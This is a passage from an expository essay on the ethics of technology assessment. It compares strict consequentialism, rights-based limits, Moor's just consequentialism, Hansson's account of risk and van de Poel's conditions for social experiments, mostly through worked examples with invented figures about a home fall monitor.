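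The assessors can do the same calculation for the home monitor, here with invented figures. Suppose they score outcomes on a scale where 0 means nobody has a monitor. If the company stores the video on its server, they estimate a 95 per cent chance that it stays secure, scored at 100, and a 5 per cent chance of a serious leak, scored at −500. If the device processes the video itself, there is no stored footage to leak, but there are more false alarms. They estimate an 80 per cent chance that most residents will put up with these, scored at 90, and a 20 per cent chance that many will unplug the monitor, scored at 20.

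- Server: (0.95 × 100) + (0.05 × −500) = 95 − 25 = 70
- Device: (0.80 × 90) + (0.20 × 20) = 72 + 4 = 76

The company should therefore choose processing on the device. But if the chance of a leak were 3 per cent instead of 5, the server would score 82 and be the better choice. The two designs would score the same at 4 per cent.

Most of the moral disagreement is about the figure of −500, which the formula does not supply. The formula also does not allow for doubt about which moral theory is true. Portmore imagines someone who thinks consequentialism is exactly as likely to be true as Kant's view that some acts are wrong whatever good they do. The act with the highest expected value would be gravely wrong if Kant was right, while another act would be slightly wrong on both theories. Portmore thinks a conscientious person would choose the slightly wrong act, much as Carmine should choose the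 third gate. This assumes that we can compare how wrong an act is under two theories, which Portmore admits is controversial.

Some consequentialists judge actions by their actual outcomes. They would say that a company that took every reasonable precaution and still suffered a leak had acted wrongly, though nobody should blame it. They can separate the two judgements because, as Richard Yetter Chappell (2024) argues in *Consequentialism*, one can be a consequentialist about action and still need other moral ideas to explain when people deserve blame.

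### Acts, rules and results that are good enough

Act consequentialists judge each act by its own outcome. This can go wrong when many people's acts combine, as they do when a technology spreads. In Portmore's example, Darcy and Dougal each have a button. The total good is 8 if both press, −10 if neither does, and −11 if only one does. Both are selfish, and neither is going to press. Because the other won't press, each produces a better result by not pressing. Each therefore acts permissibly by this standard, even though they could have produced 8 by both pressing.

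Indirect effects of technology are often negligible for a single sale but can be significant across many. One more home monitor makes almost no difference to whether neighbours look in on each other, but several hundred thousand might. An act consequentialist who assessed each sale separately could approve them all and miss the combined effect. They would have to count it when assessing a law or a national contract, because it would be part of that single decision's outcome.

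Rule consequentialists hold that an act is wrong if it breaks the code of rules whose general acceptance would have the best results. Critics used to object that this collapses into act consequentialism, since one could improve any rule by adding "except when breaking it would do more good". The philosopher Brad Hooker answered that the effort of teaching a code also counts. It would be extremely hard to get each new generation to accept a rule to care for their families except when they could do more good elsewhere, so a simpler rule may have better results overall. Act consequentialists still find it odd to condemn a harmless exception because other people would make mistakes if they tried it.

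A consequentialist also need not require the best outcome. Satisficing consequentialists require only an outcome that is good enough. If the assessors set the threshold at 60, the company may choose either design, since both meet it. This view is as strict as the traditional one, because only the value of the outcome determines which choices are permissible. Scalar consequentialists require nothing and only rank the options, so they would say that the device is better than the server and the server better than nothing.

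Both versions have drawbacks. Portmore describes a satisficer who accepts any total within 80 points of the best. The best this person can do is finish an important project at work, for a total of 190. Neglecting the project lowers the total by 10, as does each person talked out of giving to the charity Oxfam. The satisficer may skip work and talk seven people out of their donations, since that leaves 110. Pettit adds that settling for less is irrational when doing the best is just as easy. The scalar view avoids these problems but sets no standard for what a company may do. In *Deontic Pluralism and the Right Amount of Good*, Chappell (2020) thinks the three views are compatible because they are about different questions. On his account, we have most reason to do what is best, we are obliged only to do enough, and the weight of reasons varies by degree.

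### The case for judging technology by results alone

Decisions about technology involve trade-offs whether or not anyone writes them down. A company that stores video on its server has accepted some risk of a leak in return for fewer false alarms. The calculation above requires the company to state the risk it has accepted and the weight it gives to the harm. Someone who disagrees can then say which number is wrong, and both sides can see that the decision depends on whether the chance of a leak is above 4 per cent. This is an advantage over listing "privacy" and "safety" as considerations and then declaring a balance between them.

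The figures can also make a guess look like a measurement. Forecasts of benefit tend to look firmer than forecasts of harm, so people are more likely to put numbers on the benefits, and the calculation may favour the technology even when the arithmetic is correct.

Consequentialists also have a straightforward reason to count people who are absent from the discussion. Pettit holds that the good which determines right action must be neutral, so it cannot be limited to welfare here, welfare now, or the welfare of the person choosing. If a reactor's waste will poison people in three hundred years, their suffering counts as much as similar suffering today, even though they cannot vote or sue.

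Large decisions about technology affect who meets whom and when they have children, and therefore which people are born. Those who later live beside the waste might never have existed if the government had chosen another kind of power, so it is hard to say that the choice left them worse off. Pettit discusses a similar puzzle about parents who save money before having children. They will have different children from those they would have had earlier, but they can still say that their children, whoever they turn out to be, are better off. One could say the same of whoever lives near the waste. Pettit also holds that we should aim to improve the lives of people who do or will exist, not to increase the number of happy people for its own sake.

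The most searching argument for strict consequentialism is the question of why anyone should accept a worse result. David Cummiskey presses it in the *International Encyclopedia of Ethics* (2020) against people who believe that rights limit what we may do. If violating rights is so bad, it is puzzling that someone may not violate one right to prevent several similar violations. People who believe in such limits have answers, but they must explain why the greater number of victims should not decide the matter.

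Cummiskey applies the view to organ donation policy. Some countries presume that everyone consents to donate organs after death unless they opt out, whereas the United States relies on people to opt in. Cummiskey says that if presumed consent leads to much higher donation rates, consequentialists would support switching to it. A critic might ask whether a state may treat silence as consent at all. For Cummiskey, that question matters only through its effects, such as public resentment or distrust, which would count against the policy. He also thinks that technological change may require us to replace familiar moral principles with better ones. On this view, even a principle that worked well before transplants were possible needs to be justified again.

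### Three questions that separate the two positions

Three questions show how far strict consequentialism is from outcomes-oriented ethics as de Jong describes it.

| Question | Outcomes-oriented ethics | Strict consequentialism |
|---|---|---|
| What should we investigate? | Mainly the technology's possible consequences | Whatever is worth the cost of finding out |
| What counts as a moral reason? | Left open | Only the value of outcomes |
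| How should we choose? | Left open | By ranking outcomes, either directly or through rules |

Like the ethicist at the nanoparticle factory who cared about the workers' rights, a regulator may believe that residents have a right to control who sees into their homes, and that saving nurses' time could never justify ignoring it. She still has to find out how often call-centre staff open the video, whether residents understood the consent form, and whether an insurer can obtain the footage. Portmore notes in his summary of *The Oxford Handbook of Consequentialism* (2020) that what would happen if someone acted in a certain way is relevant to ethics whether good consequences are the only thing that matters or one thing among many.

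A strict consequentialist may do very little outcomes-oriented work, because investigation takes time and money. Pettit observes that someone choosing between two options may first have to decide whether to look for more information. If a study of the home monitor would cost more than it could save, a strict consequentialist should not commission it.

Sinnott-Armstrong distinguishes a criterion of rightness, which is what makes an act right, from a decision procedure, which people use to choose. The laws of physics govern the flight of a golf ball, but golfers don't calculate forces before they swing. Similarly, an act can be right because of its results even if the person doing it never thought about them. A strict consequentialist may even want to forbid people to calculate results.

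Suppose the call centre lets its nurses open the camera whenever they expect this to do more good than harm. Some will misjudge, a few will look out of curiosity, and residents who hear about it will cover the lens. A ban on looking without an alarm might have better results, even though a nurse who broke it would some night have saved a life. Cummiskey defends medical ethics on similar grounds. A doctor who killed one healthy patient to give organs to five dying ones would appear to save four lives, but hospitals depend on trust, and patients who feared being killed would stay away. Mill went further and argued that personal security should not be open to utilitarian calculation at all.

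Pettit would add an exception to most such rules. People should normally act from friendship, honesty or respect without working out the consequences, but should stop and think when a "red flag" goes up, for example when a friend asks for help moving a body rather than furniture. They do not have to keep checking for red flags, so the exception need not make them work out the consequences of every decision.

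The regulator and the strict consequentialist might both vote for the ban on looking. If new evidence showed that residents were safer and no less content without the ban, the strict consequentialist would have no reason left to support it, but the regulator might still have one.

### Can every moral view be rewritten as a ranking of outcomes?

Some philosophers argue that this contrast is an illusion, because they can turn any plausible moral view into a form of consequentialism. In this procedure, called "consequentializing", they rank outcomes by whatever the original theory treats as relevant to right and wrong. If the theory says that lying is wrong, for example, they rank outcomes that contain lies lower. The regulator who believes in rights would then be a strict consequentialist with an unusual theory of what makes outcomes good.

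A strict consequentialist who counts rights violations as bad results can still disagree with many believers in rights about what to do. Suppose an engineer discovers that two rival companies secretly film their customers. She can expose them only by secretly filming one of her own customers, an innocent man whom the culprits often visit. If each case of secret filming is equally bad, strict consequentialism implies that she ought to film him, because two cases are worse than one. Many believers in rights would say that she may not.

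To get that answer, the ranking has to depend on who is acting. From the engineer's position, her own secret filming must rank as worse than similar filming by two other people. Portmore builds a theory of this sort in which the harm someone does by breaking a moral limit counts 500 times as much as it otherwise would. Under this theory, a person may not commit a murder even to prevent up to 500 murders by others. Philosophers call such rankings agent-relative because the best outcome for one agent to bring about may not be the best for another.

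Pettit thinks these rankings depart from the original idea, which was to give everyone the same aim. A neutral consequentialist wants there to be as much respect in the world as possible. The engineer's new ranking is designed to give special weight to whether she herself shows respect. Her aim now differs from that of the engineer at the next desk, whose ranking gives special weight to her own conduct. Cummiskey's question about why anyone should accept a worse result also no longer applies, because the result that is worse from a neutral position is better by the engineer's own ranking.

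This dispute is partly about what the word "consequentialism" means. Sinnott-Armstrong accepts that some philosophers use it broadly enough to include agent-relative rankings, and thinks the important thing is to be clear about which claims are in dispute. But he also remarks that applying the label means little if every plausible theory fits it.

A more serious difficulty is where the rankings come from. Portmore reports the worry that we can construct an agent-relative ranking only after deciding which acts are right, in which case we cannot use it to decide. The multiplier of 500 looks like an example, since the obvious reason for choosing a large number is that a smaller one would permit too many murders. Not all agent-relative rankings face this objection. A mother has reason to want her own child to survive a fire before anyone has worked out whom she is obliged to rescue, and Portmore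 describes a theory that ranks outcomes by what each agent has most reason to prefer. Its defenders still have to show that these reasons do not depend on prior judgements about right and wrong.

Sinnott-Armstrong points out that a ranking in which the doctor's own killings are especially bad can still favour the transplant. Suppose the doctor wounded the five dying patients himself. If they die, he will have killed five people, but if he takes the healthy patient's organs, he will have killed only one. Many people still think the transplant would be wrong, so a philosopher who wants to match their judgement has to revise the theory again.

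In *Against The Tyranny of Outcomes*, Paul Hurley argues that some ethical theories can't be rewritten as forms of consequentialism. A rewritten theory has to give the same verdicts as the original and be genuinely consequentialist. Hurley doubts that a rewritten version of Aristotle's or Kant's ethics can do both, because some verdicts in each theory depend on a person's reasons for acting. His example, borrowed from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a gangster who pays for his coffee purely out of self-interest. By paying, the gangster does the right thing, but he doesn't act rightly in Aristotle's sense or from duty in Kant's.

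If the new ranking covers only what people do, it ranks the gangster equal to an honest customer and fails to capture this verdict. A consequentialist can repair the ranking by placing highest the outcome in which the customer pays for the right reasons. But then the "best outcome" is whatever happens when people act as Kant or Aristotle recommends. The ranking records verdicts that their accounts of good reasons already explain, and it adds no explanation of its own.

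Hurley thinks rewriting looks easy because "bring about" has two meanings. Anyone who tells the truth brings it about that she tells the truth, so in that trivial sense every act has an outcome. But she need not have told the truth in order to produce an outcome whose value justified doing so. She may have done it because she owed the other person an honest answer.

The argument about the gangster depends on a reading of Kant that, as Hurley acknowledges, other scholars dispute. Several prominent critics of consequentialism, including T. M. Scanlon, also think that whether an act is permissible does not normally depend on the agent's reasons. One might rewrite their views as rankings of outcomes without changing any verdict. But if someone built the ranking from those verdicts, the complaint that it explains nothing would still apply. Cummiskey also mentions Hurley's 2013 argument that one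 can equally "deontologize" consequentialism by restating it as a theory of duties. If translation works in both directions, its success cannot show that outcomes are more fundamental than duties.

So consequentializing makes it harder to tell the two positions apart by their verdicts alone. They still differ in their reasons, which is the difference Portmore meant to capture with the words "ultimately because". A strict consequentialist in the original sense ranks outcomes first, from a position that everyone can share, and derives right and wrong from the ranking. This matters for new technology, where people often have no settled verdicts to copy. Someone with an independent ranking can apply it to a new device, but someone whose ranking merely encodes existing judgements about rights must first decide whether the device violates any.

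## Weighing results within limits set by rights and justice

Many philosophers who accept constraints see no need to include rights in a ranking of outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* describes one way to combine constraints with a concern for results. On this view, rights and duties determine what people should do wherever they apply, and everywhere else people should produce the best results they can. Deciding where rights and duties apply is hard, especially for a technology that few people have used.

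### Justice first, then results

People can program computers to do new things faster than anyone can make rules about them. Moor (1999), in *Just consequentialism and computing*, calls the resulting gaps "policy vacuums" and proposes a way to judge the policies that might fill them. A policy here is any rule of conduct, from a law to an informal understanding.

Moor judges policies because every act is an instance of one. Whoever does something treats that kind of act as allowed in that kind of situation. People who see their acts this way think about them more carefully. A policy is more binding than a suggestion but, unlike an absolute rule, can have justified exceptions. Other people can also plan around it. If a restaurant has a policy of recording callers' numbers, a customer can hide hers or eat elsewhere.

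The assessment starts from the goods of life, happiness and autonomy, which Moor thinks all rational people want for themselves and those they care about. Autonomy here means the ability, security, knowledge, freedom, opportunity and resources that people need to carry out their own projects. People have a basic right not to have others take these goods from them. But a ban on all harm would be too strict, since it would forbid punishment and self-defence.

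Moor borrows a test of impartiality from the philosopher Bernard Gert. The assessor describes a policy in general terms, without identifying who gains or loses. She then asks whether a rational person, without knowing if she would gain or lose, could accept a world in which everyone knows they are allowed to follow the policy.

A company that secretly puts defective chips in its products fails this test, because no rational person would let every manufacturer sell dangerous goods by deception. Using an electronic system to report intruders to the police passes, even though it harms the intruders, because a general policy of letting people do limited harm to those who are unjustly harming them doesn't threaten anyone who leaves others alone. An airline may break its promise of punctual, computer-flown flights and ground its planes when it finds a dangerous fault in the software, because any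 rational person would accept a delay to avoid a serious risk of death.

Gert calls this the blindfold of justice. It resembles the "veil of ignorance" of John Rawls, who imagined people choosing principles for their society without knowing their own place in it. Gert, however, lets people behind the blindfold give different weights to the same harms and benefits. They would all reject some policies, all accept others, and disagree about the rest.

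The assessor then compares the consequences of the policies that have passed. A traditional consequentialist would insist on the best of them, but Moor allows people to choose any that is very good.

The order matters when an unjust policy promises large benefits. In 1990 the Lotus Corporation planned to sell a database with the names, addresses, incomes and buying habits of 120 million Americans, but dropped the plan after a public outcry. A consequentialist might object to such a product because people could lose jobs or insurance. Moor would object even if no one lost either. If one company may expose people in this way because it expects a large benefit, anyone else who expects one may do the same. People misjudge benefits too often for a rational person to accept that risk.

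Moor uses the same argument against giving an illegal copy of a word processor to a poor student who could never have bought it. The argument is less convincing here because the verdict depends on how the policy is described. Hardly anyone would accept a policy of breaking a just law whenever this helps a friend, but some rational people might accept a policy of copying software for people who could not have paid. Gert's procedure requires assessors to include the morally relevant features in the description, but they may disagree about which features those are.

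The test also relies on consequences, since the assessor has to ask what would happen if everyone were free to follow the policy. It resembles rule consequentialism in this respect. But a rule consequentialist might accept a code that was terrible for a few people, while an assessor behind the blindfold has to consider that she may be one of them.

### Who bears the risk

A new technology often exposes people to a risk of harm that most of them may never suffer. Risk analysts usually calculate the expected value of the possible harms and accept the risk if the total benefits are greater. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, objects that this method ignores who gains and who loses. A polluting factory in Sweden may bring the Swedish population as a whole benefits that outweigh the total harm to health, but the neighbours bear all of the health risk and get only a small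 share of the money.

In another of Hansson's examples, gas is leaking in the machine room of a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only competent repairman, who would have a 90 per cent chance of dying in an explosion just after finishing the job. Or she can release the gas outside, where each of 10,000 people would have a 0.1 per cent chance of dying from it.

- Send the repairman: 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 expected deaths
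- Release the gas: 10,000 × 0.001 = 10 expected deaths

The calculation favours sending the repairman. Hansson thinks a rational manager could refuse, because sending him would be unfair to him and would infringe his rights. The claim has to be this modest because the neighbours also have a right not to be gassed, and about ten of them would probably die if he were not sent. The example gives a reason to care about how concentrated a risk is, but it doesn't show that every risk should be spread as thinly as possible.

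The usual defence of adding up is that it saves the most lives in the long run. Hansson accepts this for frequent events. If making seat belts compulsory reduces a region's expected road deaths from 400 a year to 300, about a hundred fewer people will die each year. This averaging is impossible for an event that may happen only once, such as a nuclear war.

It is also hard to turn rights into a workable rule about risk. A right never to be endangered would prohibit driving, since every driver slightly endangers everyone else in town. Limiting the right to risks above a certain probability is hard to justify because, as the philosopher Robert Nozick pointed out, believers in rights do not usually set a minimum for harms that are certain. Stealing a penny still violates someone's rights. Hansson argues that even if a small chance of a large harm differs from a certain small harm, theories of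 rights provide no way to decide where the limit should be. Requiring everyone's consent would let each person veto other people's cars and coal fires.

Hansson starts instead from a right not to be put at risk by others which can be overridden, and asks what would justify overriding it. He tries out a series of rules, each of which repairs a fault in the one before:

1. *A greater benefit outweighs the risk.* This lets the Swedish factory endanger its neighbours for everyone else's sake.
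2. *A greater benefit to the person exposed outweighs it.* This would stop nearly all traffic, because a stranger's driving usually does me no good.
3. *Alternatively, several people are exposed to the same risk under a system that benefits her by more than it endangers her.* Drivers may now endanger one another, since each gets permission to drive in return. But people can exchange only risks of the same kind.
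4. *The risk is part of a social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage.* Someone can now put up with fumes from a factory whose product she never uses, while people elsewhere put up with fumes from one whose product she does use. But a protected upper class could also leave the dangerous work to a lower class that was barely better off than it would be outside society.
5. *The system is also fair.* She must get a fair share of its advantages.

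Under the fifth rule, which Hansson adopts, anyone who wants to expose Ms Smith to a risk has to justify exposing her in particular, not just show that the risk is worth taking.

Hansson calls the rule preliminary, and much depends on what counts as a fair share and which benefits belong to the system. A factory owner could claim that the neighbours benefit from living in an industrial economy, an argument that would excuse almost any factory. Other ways of defending a right against risk are not obviously easier. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* examines setting a level of risk below which nobody's right is violated, and requiring compensation for every infringement. It concludes that both have significant practical problems, and that the right is probably untenable without an adequate account of where that level lies. Hansson's rule requires an account of fairness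 rather than a fixed level of probability.

### New technology as a social experiment

To apply Hansson's rule, people need some idea of what the risks are and who will bear them, which they may not have when a technology is new. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, van de Poel (2015) calls a technology experimental if people have not used it enough to judge its benefits and risks from experience. Google Glass, a computer worn like glasses, was experimental in this sense, while a bridge of a familiar design is not. Nuclear power is partly experimental, because engineers have run reactors for more than fifty years but have hardly begun to store waste that must stay safe for up to 10,000 years.

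Putting such a technology into use is an experiment on society. As Brey explains, assessors who take this view first ask whether it is acceptable to experiment with the technology, and leave the question of whether the technology itself is acceptable for later. They can then draw on the ethics of medical research, where doctors also have to decide what they may do to people before they know the results.

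Informed consent is the obvious rule to borrow, and Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger had proposed it in an engineering ethics textbook. Van de Poel thinks it does not transfer well. Developers often cannot identify everyone they will affect, and a single refusal could block something that would greatly benefit society. A patient can decline a pill, but the risk of a reactor meltdown falls on everyone in the region. Consent must also be informed, and the necessary information about an experimental technology may not exist yet.

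Van de Poel therefore went back to four broader principles that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out for bioethics: avoid harm, do good, respect autonomy and be just. He compared them with three codes for research on human beings: the Nuremberg Code, the Helsinki Declaration and the US Common Rule. The principles covered all but a few of the obligations in the codes. The exceptions concerned who is responsible for what, so he added responsibility as a further heading. He then adapted the obligations to technology, which gave sixteen conditions. Brey mentions thirteen conditions and three principles in his summary, possibly because van de Poel had published similar frameworks before.

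| Principle | Conditions for an acceptable experiment |
|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | 1. No other reasonable way to learn about the risks and benefits remains. 2. Someone monitors the effects while protecting privacy. 3. Those in charge can adapt or stop the experiment and are willing to. 4. They contain risks as far as is reasonable. 5. They scale up gradually. 6. They keep the set-up flexible and avoid locking society in. 7. They do not weaken society's ability to cope with surprises. |
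| Doing good | 8. It is reasonable to expect social benefits. |
| Responsibility (and doing good) | 9. It is clear who is responsible for each part of the experiment. |
| Respecting autonomy | 10. The people affected are informed. 11. Democratically legitimate bodies approve. 12. The people affected can influence the experiment. 13. They can withdraw. |
| Justice | 14. Vulnerable people are left out, specially protected or particularly benefited. 15. Hazards and benefits are fairly distributed. 16. Harm is reversible or, failing that, compensated. |

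The eighth condition does not require the benefits to outweigh the risks, because showing that they do would require forecasts that are missing. Conditions 5 to 7 are meant to keep mistakes small enough to learn from. The eleventh condition replaces each person's consent with a collective decision. This might allow a majority to sacrifice a minority, and van de Poel relies on the later conditions to prevent that.

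Martin Peterson objected early on that the proposal to treat new technologies as social experiments replaces the old question of whether a technology is acceptable. Van de Poel answered him in *Why New Technologies Should be Conceived as Social Experiments* (2013), and Peterson then criticised three possible motivations for the idea in *What is the Point of Thinking of New Technologies as Social Experiments?* (2017). An assessor still partly faces the old question, because she needs a view of how much harm is too much to decide when to stop an experiment. But she can check today whether a company is able to stop, while she may have to wait decades to learn what its product does to society.

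Van de Poel says that nobody should treat the conditions as a checklist and that stronger moral reasons can override any of them. Philosophical Disquisitions' *New Technologies as Social Experiments* (2016) asks whether some conditions are essential and whether others may be dropped for the sake of progress. Without an answer, two committees could agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether an experiment should go ahead.

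The right to withdraw is one of the hardest conditions to meet. Mollen (2025), in *Prototype Ethics*, examines tests of technology in streets, shops and homes, where people may become research subjects without knowing it. He argues that developers often cannot uphold informed consent or the right to withdraw without severely altering the test. Mollen (2023) considers experimental houses whose residents may have to give up their home to leave the study, which he regards as a penalty for withdrawing. Similarly, if the council has cut a resident's visits because she has a home monitor, unplugging it will leave her with neither. Her visitors can withdraw only by staying away. Visitors may also be poorly protected, since Mollen (2024) finds that the safeguards for participants and bystanders often depend on who runs or funds a test, a difference he thinks is unjustified.

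### Two monitors and four rules

Suppose the company has made two improved versions of its home monitor, which warn a nurse when a resident becomes unsteady, in time for someone to help before she falls. The part-time monitor measures how long the resident takes to get out of her chair, and switches off when anyone else comes into the kitchen. The full-time monitor never switches off. It measures her stride, which predicts falls better than the time taken to stand for most people, but worse for those who use a walking frame. It also films every visitor without asking them. The following figures, all invented, are for 10,000 homes over one year.

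| | Part-time monitor | Full-time monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Falls prevented among the 2,000 frailest residents | 200 | 150 |
| Falls prevented among the other 8,000 | 200 | 350 |
| All falls prevented | 400 | 500 |
| Visitors filmed without consent | 0 | 40,000 |

An assessor could apply any of four rules. The verdicts below also cover a version of the programme with every figure multiplied by ten.

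| Rule | 10,000 homes | 100,000 homes | What decides the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best total, counting everyone equally | Full-time | Full-time | How bad filming is compared with a fall |
| Absolute ban on filming without consent | Part-time | Part-time | What counts as a violation |
| Ban that yields at 1,000 extra falls prevented | Part-time | Full-time | The threshold and the size of the programme |
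| Priority to the frailest | Part-time | Part-time | Who is worst off and how much extra weight they get |

The first rule is a simple form of strict consequentialism. Suppose each fall prevented scores 1 point and filming a visitor without consent is a thousandth as bad as a fall. The full-time monitor prevents 500 falls and films 40,000 visitors without consent, so it scores 500 − 40 = 460. The part-time monitor prevents 400 falls and films no visitors, so it scores 400. The part-time monitor would score higher if filming one visitor were more than a four-hundredth as bad as a fall.

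Under the absolute ban, the number of falls makes no difference, but the assessor still has to decide what the ban covers. A notice on the front door might count as asking for consent. Some philosophers also think the basic right is a right not to be used for others' benefit without consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a runaway trolley that will kill five workers unless someone diverts it towards one. Diverting it does not use the one worker, since the five would be saved even if he were not there. Likewise, the full-time monitor would prevent as many falls if the visitors stayed at home, so on this view it may not violate their rights unless the company uses their pictures, for example to train its software.

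The third assessor also believes in the ban, but would allow it to be broken to prevent at least 1,000 additional falls. The full-time monitor prevents only 100 more falls in 10,000 homes, but 1,000 more in 100,000 homes. If she then goes by the totals, the monitor scores higher in the larger programme, with 4,600 points to 4,000. Yet that programme films 400,000 people, so each extra fall prevented still means a loss of privacy for 400 visitors. Councils that decide town by town might never reach the threshold, while a national ministry would reach it at once. Hansson mentions a similar problem in risk analysis, where the way people group decisions can strongly influence the outcome.

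The fourth assessor counts each fall among the frailest residents as four. The part-time monitor scores (4 × 200) + 200 = 1,000, and the full-time monitor scores (4 × 150) + 350 − 40 = 910. She would choose the part-time monitor even if filming visitors did no harm. If she counted each fall among the frailest as less than 2.2, she would choose the full-time monitor. She would need new figures if she thought the poorest residents were the worst off, since they are not necessarily the frailest.

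This last rule still ranks outcomes, so a strict consequentialist could adopt it. The first and fourth assessors disagree about how good each outcome is, and neither needs to believe in rights.

### Disasters and thresholds

The standard objection to absolute limits is that they can permit a disaster. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a hidden nuclear device that will kill a million people unless someone tortures an innocent person. Immanuel Kant endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish", and an absolutist may accept that doing the right thing sometimes has tragic results. Elizabeth Anscombe held that a truly moral person would not even consider violating a moral norm to avert a catastrophe. Bernard Williams thought such situations lay beyond morality and that people in them simply act. The Encyclopedia treats Anscombe's and Williams's answers as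 evasive.

Absolutists have a better reply when the technology is new. In the bomb example we know what will happen, but a developer who says that only secret filming can prevent a disaster is making a forecast. If an alarming enough forecast can suspend a right, people who want to suspend it have a reason to make alarming forecasts. However, this only supports demanding very good evidence, so it does not help absolutists when the evidence is good.

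Most people who want to avoid both fanaticism and strict consequentialism will therefore be drawn to a threshold, but it is hard to explain why it should be 1,000 falls and not 900 or 2,000. *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (Hurd, 2018) discusses Larry Alexander's objection that thresholds are arbitrary additions to a theory that needs them only to escape counterexamples. Alexander also points out that they give strange results just below the line. In 99,900 homes, the full-time monitor would prevent 999 additional falls, so the filming would be forbidden. The council could make it permissible by installing monitors in another hundred homes and filming 400 more people.

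One reply is that public rules often need a number even when no particular number is right, as speed limits do. This justifies a council in fixing a threshold in advance, but it does not explain why a visitor's moral right should disappear at that point. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* replies differently in a debate about how much of some property a being needs to matter morally, arguing that crossing the line should make a moderate difference instead of a radical one. If the same were true of rights, the thousandth fall would somewhat strengthen the case for filming but would not turn a serious wrong into a duty.

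A threshold can also vary with the seriousness of the wrong. An assessor might require one additional fall prevented for every 40 visitors filmed. The full-time monitor would then need to prevent 1,000 more falls in 10,000 homes and 10,000 more in 100,000 homes. It would fail in both cases, and the council could not meet the threshold by adding homes. But a consequentialist who thought that filming a visitor was a fortieth as bad as a fall would reach the same verdicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the general point that a sliding threshold may be equivalent to a form of consequentialism that gives extra weight to the agent's own wrongs. As with consequentializing, the two views would then differ only in the reasons for their verdicts.

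### Trade-offs in the test for justice

Moor does not need a numerical threshold, because he applies the blindfold test before comparing benefits. A critic could reply that the test itself involves trade-offs that nobody has to quantify. The householder may harm intruders only within limits, and someone has to decide how much harm is too much. The airline may inconvenience its passengers because death is worse than delay. If assessors make such comparisons under the heading of justice, they may never have to defend them.

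The two monitors illustrate the problem. A person behind the blindfold might turn out to be a visitor or a resident with a weak hip. Some rational people would accept being filmed in their friends' kitchens in return for a lower chance of falling in their own, and others would not, so the policy is in dispute. Moor first excludes policies that every rational, impartial person would consider unjust, and this one would pass that test. But he then tells people to choose from the policies that are just, and this one might not qualify. If disputed policies are allowed, people will choose between them by their results and may choose the full-time monitor. If disputed policies are excluded, anyone with a reasonable objection can veto a policy.

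Moor could answer that people behind the blindfold do weigh harms, but unlike someone adding up totals, they cannot dismiss a loss as somebody else's, since it may be their own. That difference is real, though an assessor should still say how she described the policy, which harms she compared and whose they were. The 40,000 visitors include friends who may want a monitor themselves one day and could see being filmed now as their part of a fair exchange. They also include home carers who are filmed in six kitchens a day and may never be able to afford a monitor. Under Hansson's rule, the company would have to justify the arrangement to the carers separately, and the benefit to the residents would not be enough.

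## Meaning-oriented ethics: examining the visions instead of the results

The assessors could compare the two home monitors because they had figures for falls prevented and visitors filmed. Ten years earlier, when the monitor was a paragraph in a grant application, nobody could have supplied those figures, but an ethicist could already have examined the paragraph. Suppose its author promised that software would soon let frail people live safely and independently in their own homes. The author was assuming that frail people want to stay at home, that falls are the main obstacle, and that a machine would help them more than extra visits. The ethicist could question all three assumptions without knowing whether anyone would ever build the monitor.

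Practitioners of what de Jong calls meaning-oriented ethics ask who is imagining the future of a technology, whom those people expect to benefit, and what they take for granted. De Jong calls those who can shape these visions "impact-makers", and those who cannot but will probably have to live with the technology "impact-takers".

### Promises that steer money and attention

Before a technology has products, it exists mainly in what people say about it. Mehnert and Grunwald (2024), in *Hermeneutic technology assessment*, distinguish a "future present", a moment that will arrive, from "present futures", people's current images of the future. We can observe only present futures, which anyone can collect from speeches, funding programmes and films. *The Futures Circle* describes such images as compositions of existing knowledge, values and attitudes, so a reader can learn more from them about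 people's current hopes than about future machines.

In *Assigning meaning to NEST [new and emerging science and technology] by technology futures*, the philosopher Armin Grunwald (2017) argues that a laboratory success starts a public debate only when somebody connects it with a story about people's future. The geneticist Craig Venter, for example, presented synthetic biology as a way to solve the world's energy problem. Techniques for enhancing the human body and mind can likewise be presented as a way to even out natural inequalities, or as a way for ambitious people to get ahead of everyone else. Which of these two stories people have heard may affect whether they want the techniques to be widely affordable.

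The best argument for starting with visions is that they may shape what ethicists count as an opportunity or a risk. Ethicists need some idea of this before they can list a technology's opportunities and risks, and Grunwald thinks they often get it from whoever first told a persuasive story. If so, an outcomes-oriented ethicist who never examines the story may carefully answer a question that a promoter chose.

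Grunwald calls what happens next a hermeneutic circle, a term he takes from Hans-Georg Gadamer, a philosopher of interpretation. Somebody proposes a meaning for a technology, others dispute or amend it, and the next round starts from their revised understanding. For nanotechnology, the circle may have begun with a lecture by the physicist Richard Feynman in 1959 or with Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* in 1986. Grunwald believes that the first proposal has great influence because later speakers can change it only gradually. It may attract research money that helps it come true, or provoke enough resistance to keep it from coming true.

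The evidence for this influence is weaker than the argument requires. Grunwald says that researchers do not yet understand well how such visions arise and spread, and his account of nanotechnology is partly evidence against their influence. People were first hopeful about nanotechnology, then feared catastrophe, and later came to treat it as fairly normal. Drexler's vision of molecular machines may have helped the field attract early attention and funding, but it did not continue to shape the debate, which ended up being largely about the toxicity of particles.

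De Jong also counts conceptual work as meaning-oriented. For example, an ethicist might ask whether AI disrupts our concepts of autonomy, control or humanity. Lunshof and Rijssenbeek, who write about collaboration between ethicists and life scientists, call such work "pre-ethical" because the technology is still too immature for real ethical analysis. De Jong sees it as part of ethics, since people give a technology meaning partly through the concepts they apply to it.

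### Grunwald's turn to interpretation

Technology assessment began in the 1960s to advise politicians, at first in the US Congress, about the unintended effects of technology. *Tragedies of Technology* describes its early practitioners as optimistic planners who thought that full knowledge of the consequences would allow full control. Critics soon objected that this belief did not match anyone's experience of innovation, and practitioners came to accept that their knowledge had limits.

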